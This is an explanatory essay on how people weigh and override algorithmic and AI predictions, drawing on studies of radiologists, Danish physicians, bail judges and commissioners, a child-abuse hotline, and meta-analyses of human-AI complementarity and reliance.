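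The mistakes cancel out in this example only because of the numbers chosen. If all of the AI's evidence had been new, the right answer would have been 90%, but the same person would still have answered 66%. If none of it had been new, they should have stayed at 50%. Discounting the tool in the same way every time can't give the right answer in all three cases.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a general model of yes-or-no decisions, where some distrust can protect a person who double-counts evidence they share with the AI. But the paper's formulas also imply that, if both kinds of error are equally bad, distrust improves such a person's decisions only when the AI is less accurate than they are. When the AI is more accurate and has already used much of what the person knows, the person's own evidence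 adds little, so they should give the AI's prediction more weight.

Kong and colleagues then applied the model to data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from a language model. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the ideal weight. In a simulation, correcting this underweighting alone added about 2.6 points for people working with GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models tested, and almost nothing for those working with the weaker one. Correcting only one mistake is therefore not always harmful, and someone planning a training course would need to know how much the tool's evidence overlaps with its users' own.

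People can give an AI's prediction too little weight for different reasons. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed Alex Moehring, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiment, about a similar study of fact-checkers. The fact-checkers sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a 95% chance that a statement was true. Moehring attributes this mostly to overconfidence in the accuracy of their own information. The radiologists, in contrast, gave their own judgement roughly the right weight and the AI too little. Feedback on their own past mistakes might help the fact-checkers but would do less for the radiologists.

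*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI gave a recommendation in words instead of a precise probability. The advice shifted people's beliefs, but they still gave weight to their first assessment even though the AI was often more accurate. Giving some weight to one's own assessment is sensible, as the radiologists' extra information shows, but it becomes a problem when people are more confident than their record justifies.

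### An AI prediction and a dipstick test

The radiology experiment can't test whether people also discount evidence because it comes from an AI, since it didn't compare the AI with an equally accurate source. In the Danish experiment by Huang and colleagues, which made that comparison, physicians changed their estimates 41% less after an AI prediction than after an equally accurate dipstick test.

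Each physician read six cases. Before and after seeing a positive or negative result, they estimated the probability of a urinary tract infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. The researchers randomly assigned 179 physicians to see results labelled as coming from an AI and 193 to see results labelled as coming from a dipstick. They told both groups that the result had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. A positive result therefore doubles the odds of infection (0.8/0.4), while a negative one divides them by three (0.2/0.6).

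The table applies the physicians' estimated weights to a patient whose probability of infection starts at 50%.

| Result | Ideal reasoner | Dipstick label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Physicians used the dipstick almost exactly as they should have. On average, it changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points, and the AI label reduced this change by 7.6 points. Much of the difference came from the third of physicians who largely ignored the AI, changing their estimates by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with only 7% of the dipstick group. The physicians never learned whether any result was right, so this was not *algorithm aversion* in the sense of abandoning an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

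Physicians who ignored the AI were more likely to write that they distrusted it or did not understand how it worked. They tended to work in clinics that used technology less, but they did not differ from other physicians on measures of prescribing quality such as avoidable hospital admissions. No physician in the AI group mentioned legal liability, perhaps because malpractice suits are very rare in Denmark.

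Physicians who did use the AI responded to its positive results as strongly as others did to a positive dipstick. But they gave too little weight to its negative results, which were the stronger evidence. Those who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 38% less likely to change their minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. Huang and colleagues point out that physicians are taught to use this dipstick to rule out infection. No such rule exists for a new AI tool, and telling physicians its sensitivity and specificity did not make up for that.

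Huang and colleagues treat any difference between the labels as a mistake, since the stated accuracy was the same. But the AI drew on the patient's medical history, and the physicians had already seen some of it, including other illnesses and current prescriptions, whereas a dipstick is a new measurement. A physician who allowed for this overlap would have had some reason to revise their judgement less after the AI result. The overlap probably explains little of the gap between the two labels, though, because the physicians ignored it when the researchers told them about it directly.

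The researchers tested this in three further cases, in which every physician saw both an AI result and a dipstick result that agreed with it. They told some physicians that the AI had already used the dipstick result, so the dipstick added no new information. They told the others that the AI had not used it, so the two results were separate evidence. After two positive results, the odds of infection should have risen by a factor of about 2.4 on average in the first group and 4.2 in the second. Physicians in both groups raised them by a factor of about 3, which was too much in the first group and too little in the second.

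The double counting also affected treatment. Among physicians who had seen AI results in the first six cases, the share who prescribed antibiotics in similar cases nearly doubled when they were also shown a positive dipstick result that the AI had already used. Over three-quarters of physicians said it was important to see the dipstick result separately, although fewer than 30% thought they could interpret it better than the AI.

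The physicians used the tool only once, in written cases and without feedback, so they might use it better with experience. But the researchers had told them exactly where the evidence overlapped, whereas the radiologists knew only that the AI used the X-ray. A written notice about overlap is therefore unlikely to be enough. Moehring suggested to Krass that developers could instead train AI tools to concentrate on information that the user isn't already using. The user could then correctly treat the prediction as independent evidence. Huang and colleagues consider a different tool that combines all the test results and shows only its conclusion. This would prevent physicians from counting the dipstick result twice, but it would also hide the separate result, which most of them wanted to see.

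## When overriding the tool is justified

A radiologist who sees an AI's probability can adjust their own estimate part of the way towards it, but a judge who receives a recommendation to detain someone usually has to follow it or override it. An override is justified when the decision-maker has relevant information that the tool did not take into account, and that information outweighs the prediction. This depends on what the decision-maker knew at the time, so a good or bad outcome does not by itself show whether the override was justified.

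The extra information may be about how to respond rather than whether the prediction is right. The catheter that Adam Hart found made the routine dose of fluid much more dangerous, though it did not make sepsis any less likely.

### Broken legs

Meehl gave the standard example of a justified override in his 1954 book on clinicians and formulas. An equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would now disregard the equation, even if it works well for professors in general.

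The example is persuasive because a broken leg is easy to verify and almost always keeps people at home. Most facts are weaker evidence. A prediction of 90% means odds of 9:1, so a new fact brings the probability below 50% only if it is more than nine times as common among professors who stay at home as among those who go out. If looking tired at lunch is twice as common among those who stay at home, it lowers the odds to 4.5:1, a probability of 82%, so he will still probably go.

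Some clinicians made the broader claim that they could override a prediction because every person is unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not have an 80% chance of reoffending, because his own life determines what he will do. Meehl agreed that every case is unique, but if that justified an override, it would justify overriding every prediction.

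Replying to the broken-leg argument in 1989, Meehl and two colleagues accepted that real exceptions exist but argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many of them. Suppose a tool is right in 80% of ordinary cases, and a decision-maker overrides it 12 times, twice because of a real broken leg and ten times because of something that only looks like one. The two justified overrides correct two errors. In the other ten cases, the tool was right about eight times, so overriding it corrects about two errors and creates about eight. The overrides therefore make the results worse overall, even though the decision-maker spotted every real exception.

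For a yes-or-no decision where both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help only if the tool is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden. If the tool is right 80% of the time overall, the decision-maker has to pick out cases where it is wrong more than two and a half times as often as its usual 20%.

### Abandoning a better forecaster

People may also override a tool because they have seen it make a mistake in another case. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to choose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's future forecasts or a human's. Participants who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion* and explained that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

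An error is evidence that a tool is fallible, so it is reasonable to trust the tool somewhat less after seeing one. The participants' mistake was to switch to a forecaster who made more errors than the tool. This mistake is easy to make when the task is predicting future behaviour, because even the best available tool will make visible errors.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let participants choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. They found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Some overrides may therefore come from a wish for control rather than from information about the case.

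*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite tendency, with lay people giving more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did. The two results are compatible, because people may trust an unfamiliar algorithm until they see it fail. Professionals who use a tool every day will see it fail and can rely on their own judgement instead, so aversion is probably the greater risk for them.

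### The trial in Dane County

Researchers can easily count bad overrides in an experiment where they know the right answer. To count them in real courts, they first have to work around the selective labels problem, because no one sees how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised who saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court, of a new offence and of a new violent offence. After an arrest, a court official called a commissioner chooses between a *signature bond*, which requires no deposit, and *cash bail*. A separate formula turns the PSA scores into a recommendation. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing for a man who had missed a court date and had three pending misdemeanour cases, one over an alleged assault on his fiancée. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the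 defence wanted a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the PSA-based recommendation of a signature bond.

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner saw the PSA in half of the hearings, which researchers chose at random. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The percentages below come from its counts.

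| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 30% | 24% |
| Signature bond when the tool recommended cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

Only the right-hand column contains overrides, because a commissioner can't override a recommendation they haven't seen. The left-hand column shows how often commissioners' decisions differed from the recommendation when they hadn't seen it. Seeing the recommendation reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18.

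The researchers counted a decision as wrong if a person on a signature bond went on to commit a new offence, or if a person on cash bail would not have offended on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind of error, but randomising whether commissioners see the recommendation makes it possible to compare the number of errors with and without it. In an invented example with 100 people in each group, commissioners who don't see the recommendation give signature bonds to 75 people, of whom 15 offend and 60 do not. Commissioners who see it give them to 70, of whom 12 offend and 58 do not. If *N* people in each group would not offend on a signature bond, the number who received cash bail unnecessarily is *N* − 60 in the first group and *N* − 58 in the second. The second group therefore has two more unnecessary cash bails but three fewer offences on signature bonds, so the tool prevented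 one error overall. *N* cancels out, so the researchers don't need to know it. They do need to assume that the tool affects people's behaviour only through the commissioner's decision.

In the real data, the recommendation made no significant difference to the error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also did not find that commissioners who saw it were better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

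They also estimated what would have happened if the tool had made every decision. No group in the trial worked that way, so they calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even the best result was significantly worse than the commissioners' on unnecessary cash bail. One reason is that the tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while commissioners imposed it in about 25%. An older language model, Llama 3, was also harsher than the commissioners when given the same facts.

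The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found the same pattern over the whole study. Among people with the second-highest score for new offences, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA and 58% when the commissioner did not. But 28% of people in the PSA group and 27% in the other group committed a new offence, and there was no significant change in missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail or racial disparities.

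Danser and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. First, people with high PSA scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores, so the tool provided little information. Second, they estimate that the choice between a signature bond and cash bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If that is right, following or overriding the tool could have made little difference to offending or missed court dates.

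### Comparing judges with the tool at the same release rate

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city did much worse than their tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

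A judge may override a tool because they want to release more or fewer people than it recommends, or because they disagree with it about who is dangerous. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is more lenient than the tool but ranks defendants in the same order would do exactly as well as the tool in this comparison.

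Some of the people whom the tool would have released were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how many of them would have missed court or been arrested again. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so all the judges saw a similar mix of defendants. For defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate that share for the whole group, including those in jail. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers did not have to extend the trend far for those groups.

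By this estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. Judges' decisions raised the rate of misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, although that figure is imprecise (a standard error of 14 percentage points).

These results rely heavily on the extended trend. Without it, the researchers could only assume the best and the worst about every detained defendant, which put the share of judges who did worse than the tool anywhere from 0% to 98%. But when they extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst for the rest, the share was at least 87%.

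The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have identified them from their override rates. Experience, political affiliation and legal training did not predict which judges were better, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among them.

The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the tool lacked. The researchers built a model that predicted judges' decisions from the facts the tool used. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the other information they considered was helping. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs, which suggests that the extra information only made their decisions less consistent. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight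 to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses. They were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

This is close to what we would expect from Meehl's reply. Real broken-leg cases exist and a few judges can recognise them, but most judges who override the tool are responding to something else.

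The tool did better than most judges here but worse than the commissioners in Dane County, partly because the two studies made different comparisons. In Dane County, the researchers tested the tool's recommendations as they stood, including their harsher threshold. Angelova and colleagues removed any difference in threshold and tested only the ranking. The judges' working conditions may also have mattered. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and almost never included a prosecutor. Such a judge has little chance of learning about a broken leg that isn't in the report.

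Later work suggests that judges also respond to how a decision will look. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to recommendations changing the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. For instance, a judge who releases someone on a tool's advice may expect less blame if that person reoffends.

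Even so, *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of the research on judges, finds that risk tools have changed bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether people override a tool when it is wrong. Call screeners at the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child will be removed from home or that someone will report the family again. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory" label and the screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

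For a time, the software calculated some of its inputs incorrectly, often because a database query returned zero when it should not have. Most displayed scores were still correct or nearly so. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what each score should have been. They studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the county had to investigate by law.

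Screeners investigated 66% of the reports labelled mandatory and a modestly lower share, 57%, of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were much better at noticing when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of reports whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Reports that should have been labelled mandatory had about the same chance of investigation whatever score the screen showed.

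No one knows what happened to most of the children whose cases the screeners closed. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore used the corrected score, which they could calculate for every report, as their main standard. They also checked what investigators decided in the cases that went forward. For displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, but to only 15% of the others. This supports the screeners' choices about whom to investigate, but it can't show how many children they missed.

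The corrected score is also a limited standard because matching it doesn't show that screeners could beat a tool that was working properly. Screeners who matched it had recovered what the tool would have shown without the fault. They could do this because they had the call itself and direct access to the county's records, where the correct history was still visible. A faulty input is therefore a good example of a broken leg, since the person can see a relevant fact that was missing from the calculation.

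The screeners had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start work with the score already on the screen would do as well. Such staff might not, if Bainbridge is right that skills fade without use.

### When the person and the tool have different aims

A judge can accept that a risk score is correct and still have good reason to reject the recommendation. Suppose a tool recommends detention when the risk of a new offence is above 30%. If detention would prevent the offence, that threshold implies that detaining someone who would not have offended is less than half as bad as releasing someone who then offends. A judge who thinks the two errors are equally bad would detain only above 50%, so they would release a defendant whose risk is 40%. A more accurate score would not resolve this disagreement, because the judge gives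 liberty more weight than the threshold implies.

One way to tell the two kinds of override apart is to ask whether the decision-maker would still depart from the recommendation if they knew the score was right. If so, they have a different aim, and whether the override is justified depends on what the law and their role allow them to consider. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city may consider only the risk of missed court dates and new offences, so a judge there who detains someone for not admitting guilt is pursuing an aim the law rules out. At sentencing, judges may weigh several aims, and Angelova and colleagues note that this makes their overrides much harder to assess.

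Comparing judges at the same release rate accounts for judges who are more lenient with everyone, but not for judges who are more lenient with certain defendants. For example, a judge who releases parents of young children at a higher risk than other defendants would look like a poor predictor. The researchers looked for signs of such preferences and found similar results across defendants of different races, ages and education levels, and when they counted only violent offences. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the tool among defendants who posed the same risk, but these tended to be the more accurate judges. Concern for racial fairness therefore probably doesn't explain why the others did badly.

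Overrides do not always make decisions fairer. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier work by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges overrode low- and moderate-risk bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In their own study, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities after the hotline adopted the tool.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that Dane County's commissioners were clearly better than the tool if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that leads to a new offence. At lower ratios the results were inconclusive, and the tool was not clearly better at any ratio they tested. In a longer 2024 version of the paper, they repeated the analysis for violent offences alone. The commissioners were then clearly better even if unnecessary cash bail is only about a third as bad as a signature bond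 that leads to a new violent offence. This is probably because only 5% of cases involved a new violent offence, so most of the tool's recommendations for cash bail would not have prevented one.

Differences of aim are harder to avoid in child protection because the score covers so little of the decision. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) points out that an investigation burdens a family, while a missed case can end in a child's death. The Allegheny score estimates future removals and reports, but not how much an investigation would harm the family or whether it would help the child. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that screeners also have to consider the county's resources and whether someone has recently investigated the same family. The county therefore doesn't expect screeners to follow the score every time, and the 34% of mandatory labels they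 overrode can't be treated as an error rate.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* proposes training such tools on experts' past decisions in the kinds of case where experts consistently agree, and on recorded outcomes in other cases. The score would then reflect more of what screeners are trying to achieve, but it would also reproduce any mistakes they all tend to make.

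## Whether a more accurate tool improves the combined decision

When a hospital replaces a tool that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 95% of the time, it expects its staff to make better decisions. Researchers can check this by comparing a person who has the tool with either the same person working alone or the tool working alone, but the two comparisons often lead to opposite conclusions.

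Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call it *human augmentation* when a person does better with the tool than without it. *Complementarity*, which they call synergy, requires the person and the tool together to do better than either would alone. Augmentation may be enough if the law requires a judge to decide, since the court can't hand the decision to the tool. If the tool could decide alone, a combination less accurate than the tool needs some other justification, such as an aim that accuracy doesn't measure.

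Complementarity is also a limited standard. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that it is purely relative. A person who is right 52% of the time and a tool that is right 54% of the time achieve it if they reach 55% together. Researchers can calculate it only once they know the correct answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the tool about the next patient. It also doesn't account for the size of the gain or the time spent achieving it, and accuracy can improve overall while getting worse for one group of patients.

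### What the person adds and takes away

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, divide correct final decisions into those where the person followed a correct recommendation and those where the person overrode a wrong one. Suppose that the tool is right with probability *a*, and that the person keeps a share *k* of its correct outputs and corrects a share *f* of its wrong ones. For yes-or-no decisions:

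combined accuracy = *ak* + (1 − *a*)*f*

The person improves on the tool only by correcting more wrong outputs than they reject correct ones:

(1 − *a*)*f* > *a*(1 − *k*)

Even someone who keeps 97% of a good tool's correct outputs may find it hard to improve on the tool. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

| Tool accuracy | Correct outputs rejected | Tool errors | Share of errors the person must correct to break even |
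|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 200 | 12% |
| 90% | 27 | 100 | 27% |
| 95% | 28.5 | 50 | 57% |
| 98% | 29.4 | 20 | Impossible |

Once the tool's accuracy passes about 97.1%, this person makes the results worse than the tool's own even by catching every error.

But a better tool still improves the combined decision if the person's behaviour stays the same. Each extra percentage point of tool accuracy adds *k* − *f* points to combined accuracy, which is 0.37 points for someone who keeps 97% of correct outputs and corrects 60% of wrong ones. Upgrading from a 90% tool to a 95% tool raises their combined accuracy from 93.3% to about 95.2%. The gain is much smaller than five points because they were already correcting most of the errors that the new tool avoids.

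With a tool that is 98% accurate, the same person would be right about 96.3% of the time. If they are right 80% of the time when working alone, the tool raises their accuracy by about 16 percentage points, although the combined result is slightly less accurate than the tool alone.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

By the usual definition, reliance is appropriate when *k* and *f* are both 100%. Nobody achieves this in practice, so researchers often count how frequently people agree with a tool or accept its mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues argue that these counts don't measure the quality of decisions, and that a rise in accuracy doesn't prove that people have become better at judging the tool.

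Suppose a tool is right 70% of the time and people override it at random in 30% of cases. Their combined accuracy is 58%. A redesigned screen then persuades them to override it in only 10% of cases, still at random, and accuracy rises to 66%. But people are no better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, and they now correct 10% of the tool's errors instead of 30%. The redesign would still look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy.

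Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition, partly because it leads to contradictions. When a person with a tool does worse than the tool alone, the person apparently should have followed the tool more. Yet when researchers apply the definition to such experiments, they often find that most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong outputs, which suggests that people should have followed the tool less.

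In the earlier example, a doctor and a tool disagreed in 26 of 100 cases, and always following the tool gave 90 correct answers. Suppose that six of the disagreements involve a blurred scan, and that the doctor is right in five of those six. Her best policy is to follow the tool unless the scan is blurred, which gives 94 correct answers. Under the usual definition, she would still be at fault for accepting three wrong outputs in cases she would have got right alone and for rejecting one correct output, even though she made the best possible use of what she saw.

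Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as how often a person chooses the tool's answer when the two disagree. The appropriate level is how often an ideal reasoner with the same information would choose the tool's answer, which here is 20 times out of 26, or 77%. They divide any shortfall from the ideal into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the tool too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

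A doctor who follows the tool in every disagreement gets 90 answers right, and the four she loses are all reliance loss. A second doctor follows it in exactly 20 disagreements but doesn't notice the blur, so only two of her six overrides are right. The second doctor gets 88 answers right. She follows the tool as often as she should, so the six answers she loses are all discrimination loss. Learning how blurred scans affect the tool would help her, but being told to trust it more or less would not.

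By contrast, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) says that people who accept everything from a highly accurate system are merely complying, however well they do. By Guo and colleagues' definition, accepting everything from the more accurate tool is appropriate if nothing available to the person could identify its errors. That seems the fairer way to judge the person's decisions. But a hospital that keeps doctors in the process to catch the tool's errors needs to know whether they are merely complying, because doctors who accept everything will catch none. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, so this research is weak evidence about how appropriately doctors or judges would rely on a tool, by either definition.

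### How often the combination does better

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared performance using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. On average, people did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

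These averages combine very different results, which depended a lot on whether the person or the AI was more accurate. When people were more accurate, they and the AI together outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, people did 0.74 better with its help than without it, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Better AI was associated with more augmentation and less complementarity, as we would expect from the formula.

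Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same experimental design and the same AI accuracy for several tasks.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The figures fit this idea. Assuming that people and the AI made unrelated mistakes, and that people kept every answer the two agreed on, people settled about 86% of disagreements correctly for birds but only 60% for hotel reviews. Always siding with the AI would have settled 69% of the hotel disagreements correctly.

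The comparison with the better of the two is slightly harsh, because researchers identify the better one after seeing the results, which depend partly on luck. A more serious limitation is that most participants had little chance to learn how reliable the AI was. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten of the papers included feedback on whether answers were right.

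Person and tool together did slightly better than the better of the two alone in experiments with feedback (*g* = 0.12) and slightly worse in experiments without it (*g* = −0.17), although neither result is clearly different from zero. No experiment randomly varied whether people got feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Feedback probably helps, but it is harder to provide in a hospital, where staff may learn the right answer late or never.

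In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive the mathematical conditions for complementarity. They assume that people who already agree with the AI don't change their answer. People must be right more often than wrong when they keep their own answer against the AI's, and the AI must be right more often than wrong when they switch to its answer. If the AI is more accurate than the person, meeting the first condition is enough. The same condition determines whether a judge's overrides help.

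They then examined seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and decided again. In three of them, the combination beat both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. The gain was about 1.5% in rating ulcerative colitis, 3% in diagnosing bowel growths and 9% in detecting spinal fractures, although the spinal study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 X-rays. In both bowel studies, the clinicians were more accurate than the AI before seeing its answers.

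In the four studies without complementarity, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and their overrides did not correct enough of its mistakes. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. They may be right, but there is a simpler explanation based on the formula. A more accurate AI makes fewer errors for clinicians to correct, so they can fail to improve on it even if they are just as willing and able to correct it. Seven studies of different tasks can't distinguish between the two explanations.

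*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a broader test. It compared members of the public with GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025, on questions that included general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. The model answered 68.9% correctly, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of the people. Choosing between the model's answer and the people's based on how confident each was raised accuracy only to 69.3%.

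People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the better answer of the two would have given 77.8% accuracy. The method actually used to choose gained 0.4 of those 8.9 percentage points, because the model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong.

For the questions on which the model was least confident, Xu and colleagues also showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost the same as the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by a non-significant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. Most of the gain therefore came from people adopting the model's correct answers, and seeing its answers did little to help them catch its errors.

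### When people check less

The calculations so far assume that the person behaves the same way however accurate the tool is. But someone who seldom finds an error has less reason to keep looking for them. The table shows how less careful checking can cancel out an improvement in the tool, assuming for simplicity that the person never rejects a correct output.

| Tool's error rate | Share of errors the person catches | Errors that get through |
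|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 4% |
| 5% | 60% | 2% |
| 5% | 15% | 4.25% |
| 2% | 15% | 1.7% |

If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and the person using it catches 60% of its errors, 4% of the combined decisions are wrong. Halving the tool's error rate to 5% makes the combined decisions slightly worse if the person then catches only 15% of errors, but better if they catch more than 20%. If the tool's error rate falls below 4%, the combined decisions improve even if the person stops checking completely. Less checking can therefore reverse the benefit of a moderate improvement in accuracy, but not of a large enough one.

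Paying people for accurate work doesn't easily solve this problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers workers who can submit an AI's answer without checking it. It proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final answers, the pay needed to maintain any effort grows without limit as the tool approaches perfect accuracy. Suppose that a check takes effort that a worker values at $1 and catches 60% of errors. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, a check prevents an error 6% of the time, so it is worth the effort only if the bonus for a correct answer is more than about $17. If the tool is wrong in 1% of cases, the bonus has to be more than about $167. Doctors have other reasons to check, but they also catch fewer errors per minute of checking when the tool is more accurate.

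In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an early experiment on reduced effort, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a software job. They were to judge only the applicants' mathematical ability, which an international skills test had already measured. Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters either no AI or one that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate or always right. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, practised with it on eight applications with feedback, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

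Recruiters with the 85% tool spent less time and effort on each application than those with the 75% tool, were more likely to follow the AI automatically and made less accurate assessments. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, works out the accuracy of the interview decisions from Dell'Acqua's results:

| | Tool alone | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 72.3% |
| Less accurate AI | 75% | 75.4% |
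| More accurate AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The two AI groups differed by only one percentage point. The difference was larger relative to chance on a second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence, but it was still only just statistically significant.

These figures also don't fit the title's image of sleeping recruiters very well. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the better tool would have been right 85% of the time. The recruiters scored nearly 11 points lower, so they must have rejected many correct recommendations. Collins remarks that, if anything, they relied on the tool too little.

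Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two tools differed in more than the percentage. Recruiters read that the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". This wording may have mattered more than the percentage. Collins doubts that a repeat of the experiment would again find a difference in recruiters' accuracy, but is more optimistic about the difference in time and effort. The experiment seems to be reasonable evidence that people work less hard with a tool they believe is better, but weak evidence that their decisions get worse as a result.

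Dell'Acqua's mathematical model predicts that a more precise tool can lead to worse decisions. But it assumes, for simplicity, that anyone who makes the effort will get the right answer. The unaided recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so a recruiter who stopped checking the 85%-accurate tool would have lost much less accuracy than the model implies.

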